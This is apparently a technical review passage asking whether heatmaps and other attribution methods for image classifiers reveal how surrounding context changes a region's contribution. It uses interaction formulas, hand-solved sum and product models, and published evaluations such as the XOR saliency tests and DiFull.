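# Do explanations of image models capture the effect of context?

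## Context, local inputs and explanation methods

In computer vision, the context of an image region is everything in the image outside that region, and it can determine what the region appears to be. *Contextual vision* (Torralba, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) shows two images that contain a pixel-identical blob, which viewers take for a car in one image and an ashtray in the other. *Using the Forest to See the Trees* (Torralba, Murphy and Freeman, 2010) shows one black blob that can be seen as a plate, bottle, cell phone, car, pedestrian or shoe, though it is rotated for some of these. The paper presents this as a case of degraded images. Context matters more when the region itself provides less evidence. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) makes the same point with a keyboard, which is hard to identify on its own, especially in a low-quality image.

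Image models also depend on context, sometimes to their detriment. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, took a photograph in which an object detector (a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them) had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. When they set every pixel outside the box to zero, the label remained zebra. When they also zeroed the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label changed to cat. When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to dog. The cat's pixels were the same in all four images. In another test, they pasted an elephant into a living room at various positions. The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one.

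Those detectors are long out of date, but newer models have the same weakness. *ORIC* (2025) tests large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on objects that do not fit their scene, and reports that the models still misidentify them. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that both people and a model recognized objects less accurately in the wrong kind of scene than with minimal context.

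Explanation methods are supposed to show a person what such a model did with an image. The most familiar result is a heatmap, or saliency map, an image-shaped display that gives each pixel or region one importance score for one output. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, point out that such a map is only a mask on top of the input. The person looking at it supplies the explanation, such as "the model chose this label because it relied on that part". In a sentence of that form, the person can name both the blob and the street around it, but has no obvious way to say that the street changed how much the blob contributed to the label. Do heatmaps and other explanation methods for image models show such a change when it occurs?

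### Context effects and interactions

We split an image into a region $c$, whose pixels stay fixed, and its surround $s$, which is everything else. We write $f(c,s)$ for the quantity of interest, which may be the response of a single unit inside the network or a logit, the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. A *context effect* is any difference $f(c,s) - f(c,s')$ between two images that share the region and differ in the surround.

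An *interaction* is something narrower. It is the part of a context effect that no sum of separate contributions from region and surround can reproduce:

$$I = f(c,s) - f(c,s_0) - f(c_0,s) + f(c_0,s_0)$$

Here $c_0$ and $s_0$ are *baselines*, the values that stand in for removed pixels, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. Grouping the terms shows what the formula measures:

$$I = [\,f(c,s) - f(c_0,s)\,] - [\,f(c,s_0) - f(c_0,s_0)\,]$$

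The first bracket is the region's marginal contribution in its actual surround, which is how much the output changes when the region appears there. The second is its marginal contribution in a blank surround. If the two differ, the surround has changed what the region contributes. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) treats such differences as discrete second derivatives. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the same four terms, scaled and squared, to detect pairs of features that interact.

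A little more algebra separates the two notions:

$$f(c,s) - f(c,s_0) = [\,f(c_0,s) - f(c_0,s_0)\,] + I$$

The context effect of replacing a blank surround with the real one is the sum of the surround's own contribution, measured with the region blanked out, and the interaction $I$. The surround's own contribution can account for the whole effect. If the model is additive, with $f(c,s) = g(c) + h(s)$, the four terms of $I$ cancel for every choice of baseline, so there is no interaction, but the output still depends on context through $h(s)$.

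An additive effect of context can be enough to change a label. The 2010 detector of Torralba and colleagues combined a classifier for small patches with a coarse summary of the whole scene, which it used to predict how many cars to expect and at what height in the image. By Bayes' rule, such a prediction multiplies the odds that a patch contains a car, so it adds a constant to the log-odds. If we ignore the system's constraint on the total number of cars, a street scene adds the same amount to the log-odds of any patch at a given height, whatever the patch contains. This effect involves no interaction between patch and context, but it can still push an ambiguous patch over the threshold for being labelled a car. A changed label, as with the zebra that became a cat, therefore does not establish that the surround changed the region's contribution.

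Whether there is an interaction also depends on which output is measured, so a claim about one should name the output. Converting those additive log-odds to probabilities generally stops the four terms from cancelling, because adding a fixed amount to the log-odds changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1. Tsang and colleagues work with logits.

A non-zero $I$ for any pair of baselines shows that the model is not additive, but a non-additive model can also give zero for one pair. Tsang and colleagues give $\max(0, c+s)$ as a simple case of an interaction. With zero baselines, the four terms of $I$ cancel when both inputs are positive, but not when $c$ is positive and $s$ is negative.

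No baseline truly removes an object's surroundings, because it replaces them with something else, such as black pixels. In the cat example, filling the area outside the box with zeros gave one label and filling it with noise gave another, though either could be taken to mean "no background". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images because black pixels are themselves features. They prefer a blurred or average image. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image classifiers, uses the zero baseline and describes it as standard practice. Both are probably right, since the zero baseline can be standard practice and still be a poor choice.

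### How the surround reaches a unit

A convolutional network computes each layer by sliding small filters across the layer before it. A unit (one number at one position in one layer) therefore depends directly on only a few neighbouring values in the previous layer. Those values depend on their own neighbours, so the part of the image that can influence a unit, called its *receptive field*, grows with every layer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a small example in which a unit depends on four elements of the layer below and, through them, on nine elements of the input. With $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters that move one step at a time, the receptive field is a square with sides of $1 + n(k-1)$ pixels. Layers that subsample, for instance by keeping every second position, multiply its size.

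A pixel inside a unit's receptive field may have little influence on that unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each input pixel's impact by the derivative of the unit with respect to that pixel. Pixels at the centre reach the unit along many paths through the network and pixels at the edge along few, so the impact falls off roughly as a bell curve. In their theory, the width of that curve grows with the square root of the depth, while the full field grows in proportion to depth. Their simulations gave an exponent of 0.56, close to the theoretical 0.5. The theory assumes untrained networks or uniform filters, and in their experiments training enlarged the effective field. Even so, an architecture diagram shows only which surrounding pixels could affect a unit, so the actual influence has to be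 measured.

Reach also does not create interaction. A stack of convolutions with nothing in between computes one large weighted sum of pixels, so each pixel's contribution is independent of the others. Interaction comes from the nonlinear steps, usually rectification (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. If the surround pushes a unit's total below zero, the region's share of that total disappears from the output. As a result, Luo and colleagues note, a pixel's influence in a rectified network depends on the input as well as the weights. Max pooling also creates interaction because it passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood, so a strong response to the surround can prevent the response to the region from contributing. Average pooling is a sum and adds no interaction.

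Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that pooling made their detectors sensitive to context. A detector pools features over a rectangle that includes background along with the object, and each pooled feature can draw on pixels beyond the rectangle. They also raised the possibility that context has an effect outside the network's units, through non-maximum suppression, a final clean-up step that discards boxes overlapping a more confident one. If a pasted object removes one box, a second box that the first had suppressed may reappear, and such changes can spread across the image. When they scanned an object across each of 29 images, 4.5% of the placements that covered none of the original objects still altered the detection of at least one of them, under a fairly loose matching rule. This figure does not separate changes that arose in the network from changes that arose in the clean-up step.

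Vision transformers mix information across an image by other means. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turn each patch into a vector. Each layer then applies *self-attention*. From the vector of every patch $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are three further vectors, and the patch receives a weighted average of all the values:

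$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, so there is no gradual widening as in a convolutional network. Interaction is built into the operation, because the weight $a_{ij}$ depends on the content of both patches and then multiplies the value. The weights for each patch also sum to one. A new patch that matches the query well takes weight away from all the others, including patches that have not changed.

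Displaying these attention weights is not enough to explain why the model gave its answer. Sarpong and Commey review work that found quite different weights producing nearly the same predictions.

### The explanation methods and their formulas

Most of the relevant methods are *attribution methods*, which divide credit for a model's output among parts of the input. Below, $x$ is the image, $x'$ a baseline image, $f$ the logit for one class, and $\phi_i$ the score for pixel or region $i$.

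The **gradient** is the cheapest. It measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient heatmaps usually show the absolute value of the gradient for each pixel, summed over the colour channels. The gradient is calculated at the actual image, so context affects the heatmap, but only by changing the slope at that one point. Where the output has levelled off, an important pixel can score near zero.

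**Integrated gradients** deals with levelling off by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline image to the real one:

$$\phi_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(x' + t\Delta)\,dt, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the slope with respect to pixel $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image.

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The total therefore includes the effect of any interaction, divided among the pixels in a way that depends on the path and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum of, say, fifty steps. *AGOP as Explanation* warns that the method can fail when pixel values are multiplied together, because the gradient at each pixel may then be small even for pixels that carry the signal.

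**Occlusion** covers a region and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_c = f(c,s) - f(c_0,s)$$

This score is the first bracket of the grouped formula for $I$, so it equals the region's contribution in a blank surround plus the whole interaction. The score from covering the surround instead of the region also contains the whole interaction. Adding the two scores therefore counts $I$ twice, which is why occlusion scores need not sum to the change in output.

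**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels or regions. If there are $d$ of them and $v(S)$ is the output when only those in the set $S$ are visible, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{r}\big(v(B_r + i) - v(B_r)\big)$$

where $r$ runs over the $d!$ possible orders of the regions, $B_r$ is the set of regions that come before region $i$ in order $r$, and $B_r + i$ is that set with region $i$ added.

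In words, reveal the regions in a random order, note how much the output changes when region $i$ appears, and average over all orders. With just two players, region and surround, this works out as

$$\phi_c = [\,f(c,s_0) - f(c_0,s_0)\,] + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

and the surround's score contains the other half of $I$. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ combinations, which is generally out of reach beyond about twenty regions, so programs work from samples.

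**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs that result. With $z_i = 1$ where region $i$ is visible and $0$ where it is hidden, it chooses the coefficients of

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

to minimise $\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(x_z) - g(z)]^2$, usually with a penalty for using many regions. Here $x_z$ is the partly hidden image, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The fitted model contains no product of two regions. Whatever interaction the network has must end up either in the individual coefficients or in the error of the fit.

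**Grad-CAM** works on a late convolutional layer instead of on pixels. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of that layer, the grid of responses to one filter, then

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The program enlarges the result to the size of the image, so the heatmap can be no finer than the layer, in common networks a grid of 7 × 7. Two features of the formula bear directly on context. The final ReLU discards negative values, and with them any place whose net effect is to lower the score. And each cell of the grid has a receptive field far larger than the square it covers on the heatmap, so a bright cell over an object may owe its value to pixels well outside the object.

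**Feature visualization** is not an attribution method and needs no image to explain. It searches for an input that strongly excites a chosen unit $h$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[\,h(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

starting, usually, from random noise and following the gradient upward, with a penalty $R$ that keeps the picture from dissolving into meaningless high-frequency patterns. The result is a picture of what the unit responds to. It may include a preferred surround, but one such picture has nothing to compare that surround with.

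All the attribution methods on this list return one number per pixel or region. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, argue that most such methods capture the separate effects of features but overlook their joint effects. The algebra above suggests a slightly different problem. A feature's score often includes all or half of its interaction with another feature, but readers cannot separate that part from the rest of the score. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. If temperature changes how much wind speed matters, both receive a score, but the scores alone don't show that the effect of one depends on the other.

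Some methods score pairs or groups of inputs instead. Butler and colleagues apply integrated gradients twice, which gives a score for every pair of inputs. If the model is additive, the score for any two different inputs is zero. On synthetic data with eight inputs and known interactions, the method recovered the right pairs. Images are harder because a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixel positions, and even more groups of three. Mehrotra and colleagues keep the search manageable by starting from one promising pixel in each segment of the image and merging in the pixels that interact with it most strongly. They keep five such sets per image. This is sensible, but merging within segments favours interactions inside an object, and the blob and the street lie in different segments.

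### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it agrees with what the model actually computes, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing. It can have either property without the other. A common check compares a heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sarpong and Commey describe how this check can mislead. If the model relies on the background but the heatmap highlights the object, the heatmap gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about the model. This error is especially serious for research on context because it hides the model's reliance on the background.

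Another common check removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. It needs no human judgement, but it does need a baseline. An image full of grey holes may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason. Comparing methods with each other doesn't settle the matter either. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which six attribution methods ranked the features of the same predictions so differently that the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5. They argue that much of this disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. For example, occlusion includes the whole of $I$, while Shapley values include half of it.

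A case must answer three questions before it can show whether an explanation captured the effect of context. First, does anyone know how the surroundings affect the model's computation, for instance because they built the model by hand, designed the data around a known rule, or changed the surroundings and measured the response? Second, what did the explanation method return for that same model and those same images? Third, did anyone score the result against the known computation, or did they only look at it and judge it reasonable? For the elephant in the living room, Rosenfeld and colleagues partly answered the first question. They measured that the surroundings changed the detector's output, but could only list possible reasons for the change.

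## Two small models that receive the same heatmap

An explanation is easiest to check on a model small enough to solve by hand, because the formula shows how context enters the computation. Let the number $c$ represent the region and the number $s$ the surround. Model A outputs $c+s$, and model B outputs $c \times s$. With positive inputs, both models have a context effect, since raising $s$ raises the output. But the surround changes what the region contributes only in B, because adding 1 to $c$ always adds 1 to the output of A but adds $s$ to the output of B.

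### A sum and a product

When $c = s = 2$, both models output 4. Zero stands for a removed input, so integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$. In A, the slope with respect to $c$ is 1 throughout, so $c$ scores $2 \times 1 = 2$. In B, the slope equals the current value of $s$, which rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1, so $c$ also scores 2. By the same calculation, $s$ scores 2 in both models as well.

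Shapley values give the same result by a different calculation. In A, revealing $c$ adds 2 whether it comes first or second. In B, it adds nothing if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 2. The table gives the scores for $(c, s)$ and shows what happens when $s$ rises to 3 while $c$ stays at 2.

| | A, $s=2$ | B, $s=2$ | A, $s=3$ | B, $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
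| Integrated gradients | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Shapley values | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 3) | (6, 6) |

At $s=2$, the gradient and occlusion scores are twice as large in B as in A. But heatmap programs usually rescale the scores so that the largest gets the brightest colour, which makes every map in the first two columns (1, 1). LIME also gives (2, 2) for both models if it weights all four combinations of visible and hidden inputs equally. Its linear fit is exact for A and off by 1 at every point for B, so the fit error distinguishes the models even though their LIME maps are identical.

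In the two columns for $s=3$, the integrated gradients score of $c$ stays at 2 in A but rises to 3 in B, although $c$ itself is unchanged. We can therefore tell the models apart by comparing two maps of the same region in different surrounds, but not from one map alone.

This works because, with two players, the region's Shapley value is its contribution in a blank surround plus half the interaction $I$. If only the surround changes, the first term stays fixed, so the region's score changes by half the change in $I$. In an additive model that change is always zero, but a zero change doesn't prove that a model is additive. For example, a third model could output $c$ when $s$ exceeds 1 and zero otherwise. Its Shapley score for $c$ is 1 at both $s=2$ and $s=3$, yet the region's whole contribution depends on the surround. To reveal this dependence, the two surrounds have to differ in a way that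 changes how the region affects the output.

The comparison also requires raw scores. If the program rescales each map separately, A's map goes from (1, 1) to (0.67, 1) and B's stays at (1, 1). The region then appears to fade in A, where its contribution did not change, and to hold steady in B, where its contribution grew. Anyone who compares two ordinary heatmaps by eye can make this error.

For the first pair of inputs, the interaction is

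$$I_A = 4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0, \qquad I_B = 4 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 4$$

With a baseline of zero, the whole output of B is interaction, and neither input does anything alone. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, $I_A$ is still zero but $I_B = 4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. In general, $I_B = (c-c_0)(s-s_0)$. Moving the baseline leaves the model unchanged but alters how much of the product counts as a separate contribution, because $c$ already affects the output when the blank surround is 1. On photographs, switching the fill-in colour from black to grey can have the same effect. The comparison across surrounds still works with the new baseline, though the signal is weaker. The integrated-gradients score of $c$ rises from 1.5 to 2 in B and stays at 1 in A.

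### AND, OR and XOR

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the product becomes the logical relation AND. OR is $c+s-cs$, and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, is $c+s-2cs$. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the scores are:

| | Output | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Occlusion | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| OR | 1 | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | −1 |
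| XOR | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −2 |

The first two methods give AND and OR the same map, even though AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one. Occlusion gives both inputs of OR a zero because removing either one alone doesn't change the output. For XOR, Shapley values and integrated gradients give both inputs a zero, the same score an irrelevant input would get. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) criticizes additive explanations for hiding both suppression and synergy between features in this way.

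Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested trained networks on relations of this kind. They built 21 datasets of short symbol sequences from logical formulas. In most of them, several AND, OR or XOR gates feed a final gate that sets the class. The sequences also include irrelevant inputs for comparison, because an input needed for the answer should score higher than any irrelevant one. They generated every combination of inputs and trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers. The main results come from the roughly three quarters of networks that reached 100% accuracy. They then applied whichever of 14 attribution methods suited each architecture.

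No method passed consistently. Integrated gradients did best, but in 26% of samples, averaged over the classes, at least one needed input scored below the highest irrelevant one. The figure was 45% for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and 46% for Grad-CAM. Many methods did worse when the class depended on several inputs together, as in a true AND or a false OR, than when any one input was enough. Grad-CAM showed the opposite pattern. All the methods struggled with XOR.

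The hand calculation explains the failures on XOR but not those on AND, where each relevant input should get ½ and each irrelevant input 0. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the networks are partly responsible. A network can classify every sample correctly while irrelevant inputs still slightly change its logits, and a method that reports this influence is faithful to the network. The miss rates therefore reflect both errors of the explanation methods and quirks of the networks, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

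In the same experiment, Schwenke and Atzmueller tested scores for pairs of inputs. For each class, a table recorded the average score for every pair of values at every pair of positions. A simple classifier then added up the entries that matched a new sample. With attention weights as the scores, it reproduced the network's answer in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for a table of single inputs. The pair table did better for all 14 methods, but only four of them produce genuine pair scores. For the others, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the single scores into a square grid, and Grad-CAM reached 75% that way. SHAP-IQ, which estimates real interactions, reached 61%. Much of the gain must therefore come from recording which values occur together, and less from measuring how they interact. Schwenke and Atzmueller also point out that a simple explanation of an XOR of $n$ inputs needs scores for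 groups of $n$, so pair scores would not be enough for an XOR of three inputs.

They argue that XOR is rare in photographs, since a dog in the picture does not rule out a cat. That is plausible when the task is to list objects, but the argument does not cover surroundings that reverse what a region means, which is a case of XOR.

### Scores for pairs of regions

A pairwise interaction score extends $I$ to an image with many regions. For regions $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of other visible regions, it starts from the same four terms:

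$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S+i+j) - v(S+i) - v(S+j) + v(S)$$

and averages them over the possible sets $S$. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies this to pairs of an image patch and a word. A positive average means that the two add more together than separately. A negative one means conflict or redundancy.

The alternative is to use derivatives. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduced integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients to their own output. For model A at $(2,2)$, the result is 2 for each input paired with itself and 0 for the mixed pairs. For B, all four entries are 1. The mixed entries distinguish the models, but B's region also gets a score of 1 with itself, although $c$ alone does nothing. Half the interaction is assigned to what appear to be individual effects.

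*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) removes this leak with a procedure similar to the comparison of two maps above. The procedure measures how much the score of region $i$ changes when region $j$ appears, averaged over the other visible regions. The scores can come from any attribution method that works on masked inputs. In model B, the score of $c$ is 0 when $s$ is hidden and 2 when $s$ is visible, so $c$ has an individual effect of 0 and $s$ has an effect of 2 on the score of $c$. In model A, $c$ has an individual effect of 2 and $s$ has an effect of 0 on the score of $c$.

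These effects have a direction, from $j$ to $i$, so they seem well suited to measuring what a surround does to a region, but the direction should be interpreted with some caution. In the paper's example, $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, integrated gradients assigns a third of the interaction to the effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$ and two thirds to the reverse, while Shapley values assign half to each. The model is the same in both cases, so the asymmetry comes at least partly from the rule for dividing credit.

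Another problem with using derivatives is that ordinary image networks are built from rectifiers, which makes them piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, however strongly their inputs interact. Mehrotra and colleagues replace the rectifier with a smooth curve for this step, while *SmoothHess* (2023) keeps the network unchanged and smooths its output function. Mehrotra and colleagues also keep only pairs whose second derivative is above a threshold, and they take absolute values when they score the resulting sets. Their final map therefore cannot show that one part of an image suppresses the contribution of another.

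The main obstacle to all of this is the amount of computation. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image with 196 patches and a caption of 30 word pieces. There are 25,425 pairs to score, and an exact result would require running the model on $2^{226}$ combinations of visible pieces. They estimate the pair scores by regression on a random sample of about two million combinations. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the sampled outputs and calculate the trees' interactions exactly. In one illustration, they explain an image–text model with 2,048 runs. The trees only approximate the model, and the sampling correction for their errors gets noisier as the number of regions and the size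 of the groups grow. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 regions. Tests of such estimators on images often use even fewer. For example, *PolySHAP* (2026), which estimates ordinary Shapley values with the help of interaction terms, divides each image into between 9 and 16 regions.

Most of these pairs are unnecessary for measuring the effect of context, though. We can treat one chosen region and everything else as a single pair, and computing its interaction takes four runs of the model. The result does not show which part of the surround is responsible for the interaction.

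Most recent applications concern CLIP and its relatives, which score how well a caption fits an image. A 2025 study by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues combined four photographs into a grid, named one or more of the objects in the caption, and measured how much of the interaction linked each word to the right photograph, where chance is 0.25. Shapley values scored 0.70 with one object named but only 0.37 with four, while Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli ran the same kind of test on another version of CLIP. With four objects named, a gradient-based heatmap scored 0.25, and the version that measures how words change the heatmap scored 0.84.

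The gap is large, partly because a single heatmap has no entries that link a patch to a word, so it cannot do well once there are several words to match. The answers counted as right are also assumptions about what a good model should do, and nobody has verified them inside CLIP. In one example from the 2025 study, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch of the image that read "dollar". A scoring rule that pairs the word with the toy would count this as an error in the explanation, but the explanation may well be accurate and the error in the model.

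These studies measure how a word changes a patch's contribution when the image is held fixed. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) does the same for a medical model. The calculation also returns scores for pairs of patches, where an effect of the surroundings on a region would appear, but the grid test doesn't use them.

Even a correct interaction score may not show what role a feature plays. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) sorted features in tabular data, such as insurance records, by their role in each prediction. A feature's Shapley value, even with its individual and interaction parts listed separately, distinguished "redundant" features from "gated" ones with an accuracy of 0.66, which is close to guesswork. Adding the combined score of all the other features raised the accuracy to 0.96.

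### Patches that are enough on their own

Another approach is to find which parts of the image are enough to produce the model's answer, instead of dividing credit among them. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cut each image into a 7 × 7 grid and blurred all but a few patches. They searched for the smallest sets of visible patches that kept the probability of the predicted class at 90% or more of its value for the full image. Then they removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the reduced sets that still kept at least half of the original probability.

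In both model A and model B, only the region and surround together reach 90% of the output. Removing either one leaves A with half its output and B with none, so the count of reduced sets that pass is two for A and zero for B. Under OR, two separate sets reach 90%, each with one input. The method can therefore use a single image to distinguish relations that share a heatmap, because it reports the outputs for several masked versions instead of merging them into one score per region.

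Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Jiang and colleagues found two broad styles of network behavior. Networks they call compositional behave more like the sum, in that removing a patch lowers confidence a little. Disjunctive networks reach high confidence from any of several small sets of patches, but lose it quickly when a patch is missing from the set. On average, 7,268 reduced sets per image passed the 50% mark for the Swin transformer, compared with 297 for the convolutional network ResNet50. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, had 5,360, so attention was not the deciding factor.

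They traced much of the difference to normalization, the step that rescales activations inside a network. In a ConvNeXt with small filters, changing from layer normalization, which rescales across channels, to batch normalization, which treats each channel separately, cut the count from 3,090 to 673. Larger sufficient sets have more subsets, which inflates the counts for some architectures. This comparison is the most convincing in the study because both versions had the same number of sufficient sets (9.31 per image), with nearly the same average size (6.56 and 6.50 patches).

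The results describe tendencies over thousands of images, and Jiang and colleagues stress that any of the networks can use either strategy on a particular image. The results also depend on the 90% and 50% cut-offs, and on the use of probabilities, which can create interactions that the logits do not have. The context changes only by blurring patches, so the counts measure how much a patch relies on the presence of others, but not what it would contribute in a different scene.

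### Completeness in parts of an image

Shapley values, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in output from the baseline. In the example above, (2, 2) is complete for both models, so completeness does not guarantee that a heatmap distinguishes them. *Soft Local Completeness* (Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a flat map becomes complete when multiplied by the right constant.

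They propose to apply the requirement locally. If only part of the image is visible, the scores in that part should add up to the model's response to that part alone. Their motivating example is a photograph of an owl. The model's response is 0.8 for the full picture and for three versions with different areas blacked out, so all the credit must go to the strip that remains visible in all four, which contains the owl. The argument assumes that each version shows either the whole object or none of it, so it doesn't cover the case in which half of what the model needs is visible.

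No heatmap can satisfy local completeness for model B. With only $c$ visible the output is 0, so $c$ must score 0, and the same holds for $s$. With both visible, however, the two scores must add up to 4. For model A, the scores (2, 2) satisfy local completeness in all three cases. In general, a heatmap can satisfy local completeness for every combination of regions if and only if the regions do not interact in the model. If they do interact, no choice of explanation can satisfy it.

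Weiss Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions often cannot all hold for real images, so their method looks for the map that violates them least in total over many random masks. Their formula, without the terms that smooth the map and keep it sparse, gives (1, 1) for B with the three masks just described, which accounts for only half of the output. The scores also depend on the choice of masks, approaching 2 if most masks show both inputs and 0 if most hide one of them. The method tunes the proportion of visible patches for each image or each model, so the score of a region that does nothing alone partly reflects that setting.

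The compromise works well on standard tests. For a DenseNet classifier on ImageNet, it scored 51.4 on a measure that rewards maps for putting influential pixels first, against 46.7 for the best competing method. But a map can put pixels in a useful order without showing that they depend on one another. After rescaling, the maps for A and B are again identical, but the remaining violations differ. They are all zero for A, while for B the scores overshoot by 1 when either input is alone and fall short by 2 when both are visible. The method already calculates these violations in order to make them small. If they were printed beside the heatmap, a reader could tell the two models apart from a single image.

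## Tests in which the relevant image regions are known in advance

Trained image networks are too large for researchers to work out by hand which regions matter, so they test heatmaps in settings where they can control this. One method is to restrict the model, for instance by cutting its connections so that part of the image cannot affect the output. Another is to generate images whose labels follow a known rule and train a network on them. With cut connections, researchers know for certain what can influence the output, but nobody would use such a network in practice. Training on a known rule works with an ordinary network, but the network may have found a different way to get the labels right.

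### Networks with part of the image cut off

An older test, the grid pointing game, arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. It scores a heatmap for one class by the share of positive credit that falls in the matching cell:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive credit inside the cell}}{\text{positive credit in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that a faithful heatmap can still score low. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the logit for one breed may depend on features of the other dog, and a faithful heatmap should then highlight both.

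Their alternative, DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), rules this out. In an ordinary classifier, the convolutional layers process the whole image, and a final stage, the classification head, pools the results into one logit per class. DiFull passes each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own head, which is equivalent to zeroing every weight that links one cell to another cell's output. Changing the other three photographs then cannot alter a cell's logit, so the context effect is exactly zero and any credit outside the cell is an error. Blacking out the other cells would not guarantee this, because the black squares could still affect the output.

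Rao and colleagues applied 11 methods to two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and computed 2,000 heatmaps per method. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. In each grid, the bottom-right photograph belonged to the same class as the top-left one, so a method that merely highlights everything typical of a class would highlight both.

The gradient, integrated gradients and two related methods scored close to 1. This is a weak achievement, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by construction. Occlusion did well for a similar reason, because covering a disconnected cell does not change the output. Grad-CAM, however, credited both photographs of the repeated class. Its weight $\alpha_k$ is the gradient averaged over all positions, so it does not depend on which cell the gradient came from. Multiplying a feature map by that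 weight highlights every place with the right features, including places that cannot influence the output. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each position separately, avoided the error. RISE did poorly because it shows the network many randomly masked copies of the image and credits all the visible pixels with the resulting score. A disconnected pixel therefore gains credit whenever it is visible together with a useful one.

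*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found the same pattern in seven convolutional networks. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer by fixed rules. LRP scored near 1, but it can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rewriting a network without changing its function can even make LRP give high credit to pixels that have no influence on the output.

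Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check that any faithful method should pass. It does not test how a method divides credit inside the cell. It also detects only one kind of mistake about context, reporting an influence where none exists, because the surrounding cells in DiFull have no effect that a heatmap could miss.

### What a label rule proves about a network

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts from a practical worry. If a cancer centre puts a small timestamp on its X-rays and a network learns to diagnose cancer from the timestamp, would a heatmap reveal this?

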